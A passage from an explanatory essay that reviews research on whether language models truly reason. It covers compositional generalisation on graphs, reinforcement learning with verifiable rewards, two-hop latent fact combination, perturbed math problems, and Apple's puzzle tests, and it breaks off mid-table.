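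The graphs also don't require a model to choose useful steps over useless ones. Nadgir and colleagues remove every node that doesn't lie on a path from a start to an answer, so every permitted step can lead to an answer. The theorems explain how a model can produce a new chain from familiar steps, but not how it finds the chain that solves a particular problem.

### Longer algorithms and taxi routes

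Earlier experiments gave a less favourable picture of how models combine steps. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues represented fixed algorithms as graphs showing which results feed into which, and found that transformers can perform worse as the graphs become more complex. This decline is compatible with a difference in kind, but a small error rate at each step would have a similar effect. A solver that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 82% of ten-step problems without a mistake, but only 36% of fifty-step problems.

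*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models had learned the structure behind a skill as well as how to perform it. The researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as north or south-west, but no map. The models learned to find valid routes, usually the shortest ones. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the routes implied, it looked little like Manhattan. Forcing the models to take detours also made their routes much worse. The models seemed to have learned plausible sequences of turns without learning how the streets connect.

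In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the most accurate of these models, which had been trained on random walks, and found a faithful map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the model's internal activity whether the taxi was there. They also found a representation of the direction to the destination. When they disabled it, the model still made legal moves but had much more trouble reaching distant destinations.

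According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model fails because it sometimes misidentifies its current intersection. It represents 4,516 intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. If the pattern for the true intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the model makes a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. The correct pattern weakens sharply at positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides and 5.4% in a test based on Vafa and colleagues' map reconstruction. Strengthening the correct pattern or suppressing the others restored much of the model's performance.

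So a model can learn the right structure and still fail to use it reliably in unusual cases. A bad score on such cases shows that a skill doesn't extend to them, but is weak evidence that the model learned only surface patterns. Nadgir and colleagues cited the taxi results as consistent with their finding that transformers missed the structure of disguised paths. That support now looks weaker, because the model learned to track which intersection the taxi had reached, even though the text of a route doesn't include this information.

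### Is chain of thought a "mirage"?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from simpler tasks. They trained models on two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to perform two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string.

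In one test, the training data included every pair of operations except moving the first letter twice. The models got 0.01% of the problems that required this pair completely right. They always wrote the correct intermediate string, but almost always gave the wrong final answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were copying the most similar pair from training, and that chain of thought can be a mirage produced by "memorized or interpolated patterns" rather than logical inference.

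The training data made this mistake easy. When the first step was to move the first letter, the second was always the alphabet shift, so a model could learn to shift the alphabet after moving a letter and make no errors in training. With two operations and three pairs, it had little reason to learn the general rule of following the instruction at each step. Nadgir and colleagues' theory also predicts failure, because the new problem needs an edge that the model never saw. A person who understood the two operations would have no trouble, because people can usually apply an operation whatever came before it.

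The models closed the gap quickly when examples of the missing kind made up just 0.015% of the data for further training, which suggests that they already had most of what they needed. Similarly, models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to the familiar length. A single meaningless token in the question could also cause mistakes.

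Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem that a model's average test error is at most its training error, plus a term that grows with the difference between the training and test data, plus a smaller term that depends on the number of examples. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that models must fail on unfamiliar problems. For entirely new combinations, the difference is at its maximum and the limit is at least twice the largest possible error, so the theorem doesn't constrain the error.

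In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to drawing conclusions about reasoning from such an experiment. Goedecke's main complaint is that changing letters by a fixed rule is computation, while reasoning requires choosing among options and changing course, as reasoning models do when they write "wait" and try something else. Goedecke adds that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason, and that Zhao and colleagues don't compare their models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own fields.

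The objection about size is now somewhat weaker, because the current version of the paper reports similar results for models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and for existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on the letter tasks. The objection about choice is stronger, but it applies equally to favourable results from toy models, including Nadgir and colleagues' results on paths.

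Zhao and colleagues also give an example from a finished model. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, Google's Gemini correctly said that 1776 was a leap year, but then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year. The Decoder's reporter tried the question on GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro for *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, and both got it right. One question is weak evidence either way, but the conclusion in the original answer clearly contradicts the reasoning before it.

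### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning?

The models in these experiments learned mostly by imitating examples. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR could in principle teach a model methods that nobody showed it, or it could just make the model use its existing methods more often.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on any one try, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. A model with a high pass@256 and a low pass@1 can therefore solve many of the problems, but rarely on a single try.

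Models did better on a single try after reinforcement learning than before. With tens or hundreds of tries, the original models caught up with the trained ones and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 tries than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. They conclude that reinforcement learning made good solutions more frequent but added no new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions did widen the range of problems that a model could solve.

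Later work disputes how much pass@k can show. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that training too long on problems a model can already solve lowers pass@256, whether or not the model has learned something new. In its experiments, some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 tries became solvable during training. Chance can produce some of these cases, since a problem with a 1 in 500 chance of success per try has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 tries. But training only on the problems with the lowest success rates also raised pass@256 overall, which chance does not easily explain.

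Two studies of models' internal activity during this training give conflicting evidence. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained simple detectors to spot planted reasoning mistakes from a model's internal activity. The detectors worked about equally well at all 13 stages of training, although the model's accuracy on a first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They take this as evidence that the model didn't get better at representing mistakes and only learned to give its best ideas first. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. Neither result settles the matter, because a model could learn things other than how to represent mistakes, and 13 is a small number of features.

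Making existing steps more reliable can also matter more than "sharpening" suggests. Suppose training raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 70% to 95%. On a 40-step problem, the untrained model would have about a 0.07% chance of completing every step correctly at least once in 1,024 tries. The trained model would have a 13% chance on a single try. Training added no new steps in this example, but the model can now solve problems that it practically never would have solved before.

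### Learning to combine skills

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, and counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right. On problems of this length, reinforcement learning made the models more likely to succeed on the first try but not more likely to succeed at least once in 128 tries, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, did raise the chance of at least one success in 128 tries, even on problems with up to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems far beyond the models' ability didn't, presumably because the models had too few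 successes to learn from.

Reinforcement learning also extended the skill to a new setting, such as teachers and schools in place of animals and zoos, only if the original training data included enough examples of that setting. It failed when the setting made up 0.1% or less of the data, but worked when very simple problems in the setting made up 1%.

Practising skills separately doesn't seem to be enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual operations on strings, then trained it with reinforcement learning on combinations of two. The model learned new pairs and got better at longer combinations, which it had never practised. The ability transferred to a different task whose individual operations the model already knew. Imitation training on the same data had none of these effects. In a post about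 the work, Yuan and colleagues report that a model trained with reinforcement learning only on single operations became very good at them but could not combine them.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry in tasks such as editing a list. A single edit might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, counting from zero, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. A combined task might then delete the first number and insert another. Training on single edits hardly helped with mixed sequences of edits, but training on sequences also helped with single edits. Besides the individual edits, a model seems to have to learn how to keep track of a changing list and switch between operations.

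A model's earlier training still limits the methods it uses. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave a small model arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. A solver can work forwards from the start or backwards from the end. Models that had seen both methods initially chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught them which to use and raised their accuracy on harder problems to at least 95%. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%, and none came up with the other.

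Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found that a model learned new methods in a setting where they could check every step. They trained a transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter, and it got a reward only if that letter was correct. In the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time would take more than the 256 tokens the model could write.

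Before reinforcement learning, the model failed all 32 of the hardest problems, even with 1,024 tries at each. Afterwards it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 tries by reusing many valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in a single step. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This worked faster at first but then stalled, partly because the model also copied invalid steps from those attempts. Reinforcement learning discourages such steps because it compares successes with failures on the same problem.

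A similar experiment trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on logic circuits. The model learned to simplify "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in one step, although nobody had shown it this shortcut and no training problem had required it. It applied the shortcut correctly in seven of the nine test circuits that called for it.

The hardest problems in both experiments were hard mainly because of the limit on length, so the models found shorter ways to do something whose individual steps they already knew. The rewriting model developed few shortcuts when its early training included reductions mostly in isolation and seldom in chains, even if the total number of reductions was the same. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare learning these shortcuts to the way chess players learn to see groups of pieces as units. A model that has learned to replace "bae" with "a" recognises in one step what it used to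 work out in two, so here learning to reason produced a new pattern to match.

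## Combining known facts without writing anything down

The rewriting model was trained on two steps together until it could do them as one. Fully trained language models have stored many facts, and people have written down only a small share of the ways to combine them. Researchers can therefore pick two facts that a model has stored, ask a question that needs both, and require an immediate answer. This is about the smallest possible test of inference, since a question that needs only one fact tests recall. If the model gives both facts correctly when asked for them separately, a wrong answer to the combined question can't be due to a missing fact.

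Questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" already contain the steps in order: find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. They therefore test whether a model can carry out a short chain of steps inside the network, but not whether it can work out which steps are needed.

### Right answers without inference

As with radon, a model can get the answer by association or by guessing. Many texts mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, and "the United States" is often right when a question asks for a country. A model can also sometimes reach the right name using only one of the two relations in the question.

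Sohee Yang and colleagues tried to block these routes. They left out questions whose starting item and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions a model might get right by guessing or from only part of the wording. Models still answered some of the remaining questions correctly, and did much better when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) are reluctant to draw strong conclusions from such filtering because it is very hard to search all of a model's training text, so they used invented facts instead.

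For their main experiment, Balesni and colleagues made up 693 trios of two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models on these trios, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta. For 450 of the trios, the training data included a combined question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, so that the models could practise combining facts. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

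The models learned the separate facts almost perfectly. They also did well on questions that combined these facts about the 243 trios when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The order of the layers could explain some of these failures, but probably not all of them. A network that finds Hay in layer 20 can't go back to layer 10 to look up where Hay was born. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts would be in a usable order about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50%, and it is near zero. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only the lower layers on marriages and only the layers above them on birthplaces, but the model still failed. They also rewarded models for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer, but those models failed too, because they learned to do this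 only for the training questions.

Small changes to the set-up gave very different results. Models sometimes succeeded when the two facts had always appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated trios, or when only one fact was invented. For example, after training on the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes immediately name the creator of her favourite language. It had learned from ordinary text that Martin Odersky created Scala. Over 17 sets of such facts, it answered correctly on more than 99% of the invented facts, about 65% of the natural ones, and about 20% of the combined questions. So it seems to have combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could recall both.

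Balesni and colleagues call this unequivocal evidence of latent reasoning. They could not explain why one natural fact made such a difference.

### It matters which fact is new

Experiments on small networks suggest an explanation. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues found that a small transformer can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps if training continues long after it has memorised its examples, an effect known as grokking. But the skill did not extend to facts that appeared in training only on their own.

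Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated this with a finer division of the facts. They gave an eight-layer network 40,000 invented facts, along with 273,600 two-hop examples that used only 95% of those facts. The remaining 5% appeared in training only as single facts. The researchers could then test each position in the chain separately:

| Had the first fact appeared in combinations? | Had the second? | Ordinary network | Network that runs its layers twice |
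|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | perfect after long training | 100% |
| No | Yes | improves late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | near chance | 97% |
| No | No | near chance | 84% |

The network took longer to succeed when the first fact was unfamiliar, and never succeeded when the second was. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the upper layers, which learn to look up a fact only if it has been the second step of some training example. When the network is trained on a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers have to use it to look up the second fact.

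A network that runs its layers twice avoids the problem, because the second run can look up the second fact with the same layers that found the first. Since the same weights process both, training also has to make the network represent a bridge entity much as it represents that entity when it appears in the input. The benefit was smaller in natural language. The GPT-style network got 79% right when the first fact had been part of a combination in training but the second had not, and 66% when neither had.

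The same division would explain the result for Nadia and Scala. The fact that Odersky created Scala probably serves as the second step of many inferences in ordinary text, so only the first fact had never been combined with another, which is the case small networks can learn. For Russ and Hay, neither fact had been combined with another. If this explanation is right, the result should reverse when the natural fact comes first and the invented one second.

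It also narrows the bleaker conclusion of *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with one friend and one enemy. In some versions, the training text also included combined statements about half of the people, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The other half appeared only in single facts. Models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, but when they had seen no combined statements, they correctly answered only about 1% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. With the best mixture of combined statements, they correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in the first half whose two-hop questions the researchers had left out of the final training. For people in the second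 half, they answered at most about 2% correctly in all nine versions.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combinations is necessary. But people in the second half had friends and enemies only within that half, so neither fact had ever appeared in a combination before. The experiment didn't test the mixed case, where only one of the facts is new to combinations, and in which Llama 3 and Zhang and colleagues' network succeeded.

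The 76% is also weaker evidence of inference than it seems. The combined statements were about the same people as the questions, so a model may have remembered that Halloway's friend came from Ashford. Statements that named the friend, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", did not help at all on their own, although they contained the whole inference. Even the best models answered only 1% of three-hop questions correctly. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts.

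Eden Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models often identify the bridge entity correctly, but too late for the remaining layers to use it. This fits the idea that facts sit in particular layers, although Balesni and colleagues' experiment suggests that putting the facts in the right order isn't enough for a model to combine them. However, Xukai Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that the final answer can become readable in a network's activity at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, which is odd if the network always finds the bridge first.

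### A link made before anyone asks

The answer could appear first if the network had already linked the starting item to it during training. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, show how this can happen. They began with networks that had learned only single facts and failed on every two-hop question. Then they added a seemingly pointless exercise to the training, in which the network had to repeat a bridge entity it was given. With this *identity bridge*, the networks could answer two-hop questions they had never practised.

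To find out why, Lin and colleagues analysed a much simpler network, which gives every input word a list of scores for the possible answers and adds the lists together. It has no intermediate stage in which to find Hay and then look up where Hay was born. With Russ and Hay as the example, it works like this:

1. "Spouse" raises the scores of all people and "birthplace" raises the scores of all cities, so neither word favours a particular city.
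2. Training on Hay's birthplace gives "Hay" a high score for Showing. Training to repeat "Hay" also gives it a high score for Hay.
3. Training on Russ's marriage gives "Russ" a high score for Hay.
4. Training favours weights with a simple shared structure, so "Russ" comes to have scores like those of "Hay", including a high score for Showing.
5. The combined question adds up the scores for "Russ", "spouse" and "birthplace", and Showing wins.

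Without the repetition exercise, "Russ" and "Hay" have no high score in common, and the fourth step doesn't happen. Lin and colleagues prove both results for the simplest case, in which each person starts only one chain. When each starting item had up to nine possible chains, accuracy fell in both the simple network and standard transformers, which suggests that the transformers used much the same method. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large ones during training, improved accuracy and made the internal state for "Russ's spouse" more like the state for "Hay", which is closer to real two-step inference.

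Pretrained models can already repeat words, so ordinary text may give them an identity bridge without extra training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several such models on single facts, then gave them prompts that left out a relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of". The models became more likely to name the city where the author was born, particularly when they could also answer the full two-hop question. Lin and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a direct link from the novel to the city. But a model could also take "the novel" to mean its author, as a person might, and then recall who wrote the novel and where that author was born.

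Balesni and colleagues ruled out any link in the original training text between Nadia and Odersky, the creator of Scala, because nobody had written about her. Learning that Nadia's favourite language is Scala could still have also strengthened a direct link from her name to Odersky. One could test this by changing what the model has stored about Scala's creator after it has learned about Nadia. A model that looks up both facts should change its answer about her, while one with a direct link should keep giving the old name.

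Either way, the model has put together something that no text contained. But with a direct link, the model combined the facts during training, and answering the question takes only an association.

### Chains of three, four and five facts

Links of this kind are less likely to explain success on large sets of unusual questions. A model would need a separate link for every number and every use of it. In January 2026, Greenblatt tested finished models on the set of questions that includes the one about Tesla and radon. Some of the models' scores were:

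| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The *filler tokens* were the numbers from 1 to 300, which Greenblatt added after the question. They contain no information about the answer and add no layers, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. It can perhaps use these to try several ways of retrieving a fact in parallel. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

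Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined ones when it could write out its reasoning, but it did worse than the older Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately. The figures for Gemini are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but hidden reasoning could still have inflated the scores. Greenblatt put the chance of a large overestimate at just under 10%.

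One three-hop question required Gemini to take Alexander Pushkin's age at death, find the US state that was that number to join the union, and name its state flower. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. Gemini got this right but failed when the atomic number of nickel replaced Pushkin's age. Nickel is element 28, Texas was the 28th state, and its flower is the bluebonnet. Neither chain seems harder, and Greenblatt saw no strong pattern in which questions the model got right.

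Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. One such question goes from magnesium (element 12) to the winner of the 1912 Nobel Prize in Literature (Gerhart Hauptmann), then to the day of the month he was born (the 15th), and then to the element with that number (phosphorus). If each hop after the first had succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini would have got 36% of three-hop questions right, close to its actual 34%, and about 22% of four-hop questions. Its actual drop at four hops was sharper, which suggests that a constant error rate per hop doesn't fully explain the failures, though the four-hop questions may have used harder facts.

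When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions correctly. The model could then find each step by matching words in the text. So the network could usually follow a chain of four steps when it was given the facts, and much of the difficulty seems to have come from recalling each fact at the right moment.

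Later models have gone further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is rather obscure, and the limit of another model, Sol, at two or three. Its author is very confident that the questions were not in the training data, and suspects that Astra does better because it runs some of its layers more than once. That would agree with Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra does this.

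### A prediction that failed

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao hypothesised that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning, and set up two questions on the prediction site Manifold to test this. The easier one was whether, by 2026, a model could give the sum of uranium's atomic number and Leonhard Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both got it right in all 128 attempts.

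The harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead, element 82. Gemini got it right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Greenblatt thinks both markets should count as successes for the models. But Gemini got only 36% on a set of questions like the harder one, so either it was partly lucky on that question or the question was unusually easy.

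The two questions also differ in how many steps must happen in order. A network can look up uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at the same time and then add them. To name the element, it has to finish the addition before starting the last lookup. As one would expect, the models Greenblatt tested were better at adding the answers to several separate questions than at following a chain with the same number of facts.

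### When the skill appears

In smaller models, this ability can develop late in training. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, each with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of text. The prompt in the two-hop test gave the birth years of three people, then said that each of three others, such as Bob, was born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year. When the text stated the year directly, they were right at least 99.1% of the time. On the two-hop version, nearly all of them stayed close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

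Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, that score means it worked out the answer about a quarter of the time. Most of the advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu scattered 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences. Each of the largest models cost roughly $100,000 to train, so Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples to the training text early instead of waiting for the skill to appear.

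These were base models, trained only to predict text. Opus 4.5's perfect scores with tables in the prompt show that much larger, fully trained models don't have this weakness, but they don't show whether size, more text, better examples or later training removed it.

Longer chains are harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two, three and four facts. The models learned to answer without written steps, but the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, and the amount of training data grew exponentially. If each extra fact required ten times as much data, for example, a chain of five would require a thousand times as much as a chain of two. Yao and colleagues could reduce the data requirement but not remove it.

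Successive generations of models have become better at answering without written steps as their prediction loss has fallen. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee this ability. At 8 billion parameters, Allen-Zhu's linear models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text, predicted Wikipedia text better than the standard transformer did, but were worse at finding a birth year stated in the prompt once there were 500 tokens of other text. Many things improve the prediction of ordinary text, including more stored facts, but only some of them help a model use one fact to find another.

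### Does a gradual rise show a difference of degree?

Scores rose from GPT-4's 9.7% to Gemini's 60% with no obvious point at which a pattern matcher became a reasoner. For the range of questions that models can answer, it is reasonable to conclude that the difference is one of degree. Each new generation has answered more questions, with longer chains, though not every new model has improved.

However, an average can rise gradually while individual abilities appear suddenly. A score of 60% could mean that a model gets each question right 60% of the time, or that it always gets 60% of the questions right and never the rest. Both patterns appeared in the questions about Euler. Opus 4.5 succeeded every time on one question and never on the other, while Gemini's success on the harder one varied between attempts. The same average could also come from two processes, if a model answers some questions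 through direct links and others through real lookups, in proportions that vary by model.

The shape of the rise also depends on the measure. A score that counts only complete four-hop answers stays near zero while a model gets better at two and three hops, and may then climb quickly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, without letting them write any reasoning first. It rates questions from 43 benchmarks by how long a person would need to solve them, so progress on shorter problems counts even when models cannot yet solve longer ones. But even a smooth curve on this scale would not show whether models solve the problems by one process or several.

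The best evidence for a sharp boundary comes from Zhang and colleagues' small networks. With more training, the networks eventually learned to combine facts that they had already used in other combinations, but they never learned to use a fact as a second step if they had only seen it alone. This failure looks like a difference in kind in the generalisation sense, because more training of the same sort didn't fix it. But running the same layers twice removed most of the failure, with the same facts and the same training objective. The boundary therefore seems to depend on whether a network can use its own intermediate results as inputs, which a network trained purely on prediction can learn to do.

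## Tests with altered, unfamiliar and longer problems

A network that can use its own intermediate results could in principle apply a method to any number of new cases. Researchers test whether trained models do this by rewording problems, changing the numbers, requiring longer solutions, or writing problems of a type unlikely to have appeared in training. Anyone with access to a model can run such tests, and much of the public argument about whether models reason is about the results. These results are mainly evidence about the generalisation sense of the question.

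### What a drop in accuracy can show

Suppose a model is asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and it answers "radon" by working out that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Adding that Tesla was fond of pigeons shouldn't change the answer, because neither step depends on that detail. But it might change the answer if the model responds to how closely the question resembles others it has seen. So if accuracy drops after a change that leaves the logic intact, that is some evidence of pattern matching.

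But such a change can also make a problem harder for a system that does reason. Replacing 6 × 7 with 67 × 89 keeps the structure of a word problem but makes the arithmetic harder. An extra sentence makes the text longer, and it may mislead a reader who reasonably assumes that everything in a question is relevant. People have lapses too, and got about one in five of the altered riddles wrong. A steady score isn't conclusive evidence of reasoning either, since the developer may have trained the model on altered versions.

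A model's mistakes are often more informative than its score. A model that has memorized an answer tends to repeat it after the question has changed, while a model that has trouble with larger numbers makes arithmetic errors.

### Changed numbers, premises and statements

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models generally did somewhat worse when the numbers changed, and much worse when the researchers added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Harder arithmetic can't explain that mistake. The models seem to have applied the operation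 that a number in that position usually requires, although a pupil who expects every number in a problem to matter might make the same mistake.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, tested models on familiar tasks with changed premises. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, it is 100. GPT-4 was much less reliable in base nine, although the method is the same. Across the tasks, models usually did better than chance under the unfamiliar premises but worse than under the usual ones, so their skills carried over only in part.

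In 2024 Chulin Xie and colleagues tested models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. Ann must be the knight, because if she were lying, Bob would be a knight who had said something false. If Bob instead says that exactly one of them is a knight, then he is the knight and Ann is the knave. After further training on such puzzles, models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly but often failed when the researchers changed a statement. Much of their success was therefore memorisation, but the same training also made them better at puzzles they had never seen. Evidence that a model has memorised some answers is therefore not evidence that it can't work out others.

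These experiments used models that are now old. Results vary among newer models. The altered riddles, for example, misled Claude Opus 4.6 far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 another group at Apple tested what happens when a problem stays the same but gets longer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

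- *Tower of Hanoi.* The solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- *Checker Jumping.* Red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides by sliding or jumping forwards. With n of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing.* Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
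- *Blocks World.* The solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the lists. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

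Two other results seem harder to reconcile with reasoning. Giving the models the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped, even though they then only had to follow it. And Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, familiarity predicted success better than length did, which is better evidence of pattern matching than the collapse itself. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, took the results to show that even reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

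Critics soon found problems with the tests. A model needs perhaps ten tokens to write one move of Tower of Hanoi, so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) concludes that the tests failed to distinguish "reasoning from typing" and recommends accepting other forms of answer, which could include a program that generates the moves. According to the paper's acknowledgments, Claude Opus wrote most of it.

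In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. They defend their main result by arguing that models start failing much earlier. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, models typically made their first mistake around move 40, long before they ran out of space. They also reject programs as answers, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

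That is a good objection to testing models with programs, but it applies to move lists too. The method for Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so the puzzle tests whether a model can carry out a long multistep inference and hardly tests ad hoc reasoning. A model could fail because it is bad at writing a thousand correct moves in a row and still be good at finding new methods.

### How small errors add up

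If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n moves without a mistake with probability pⁿ. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 36% chance of solving it. At 99.99%, the chance is about 90%. The number of moves roughly doubles with each disk, so even a constant error rate produces something like a collapse:

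| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
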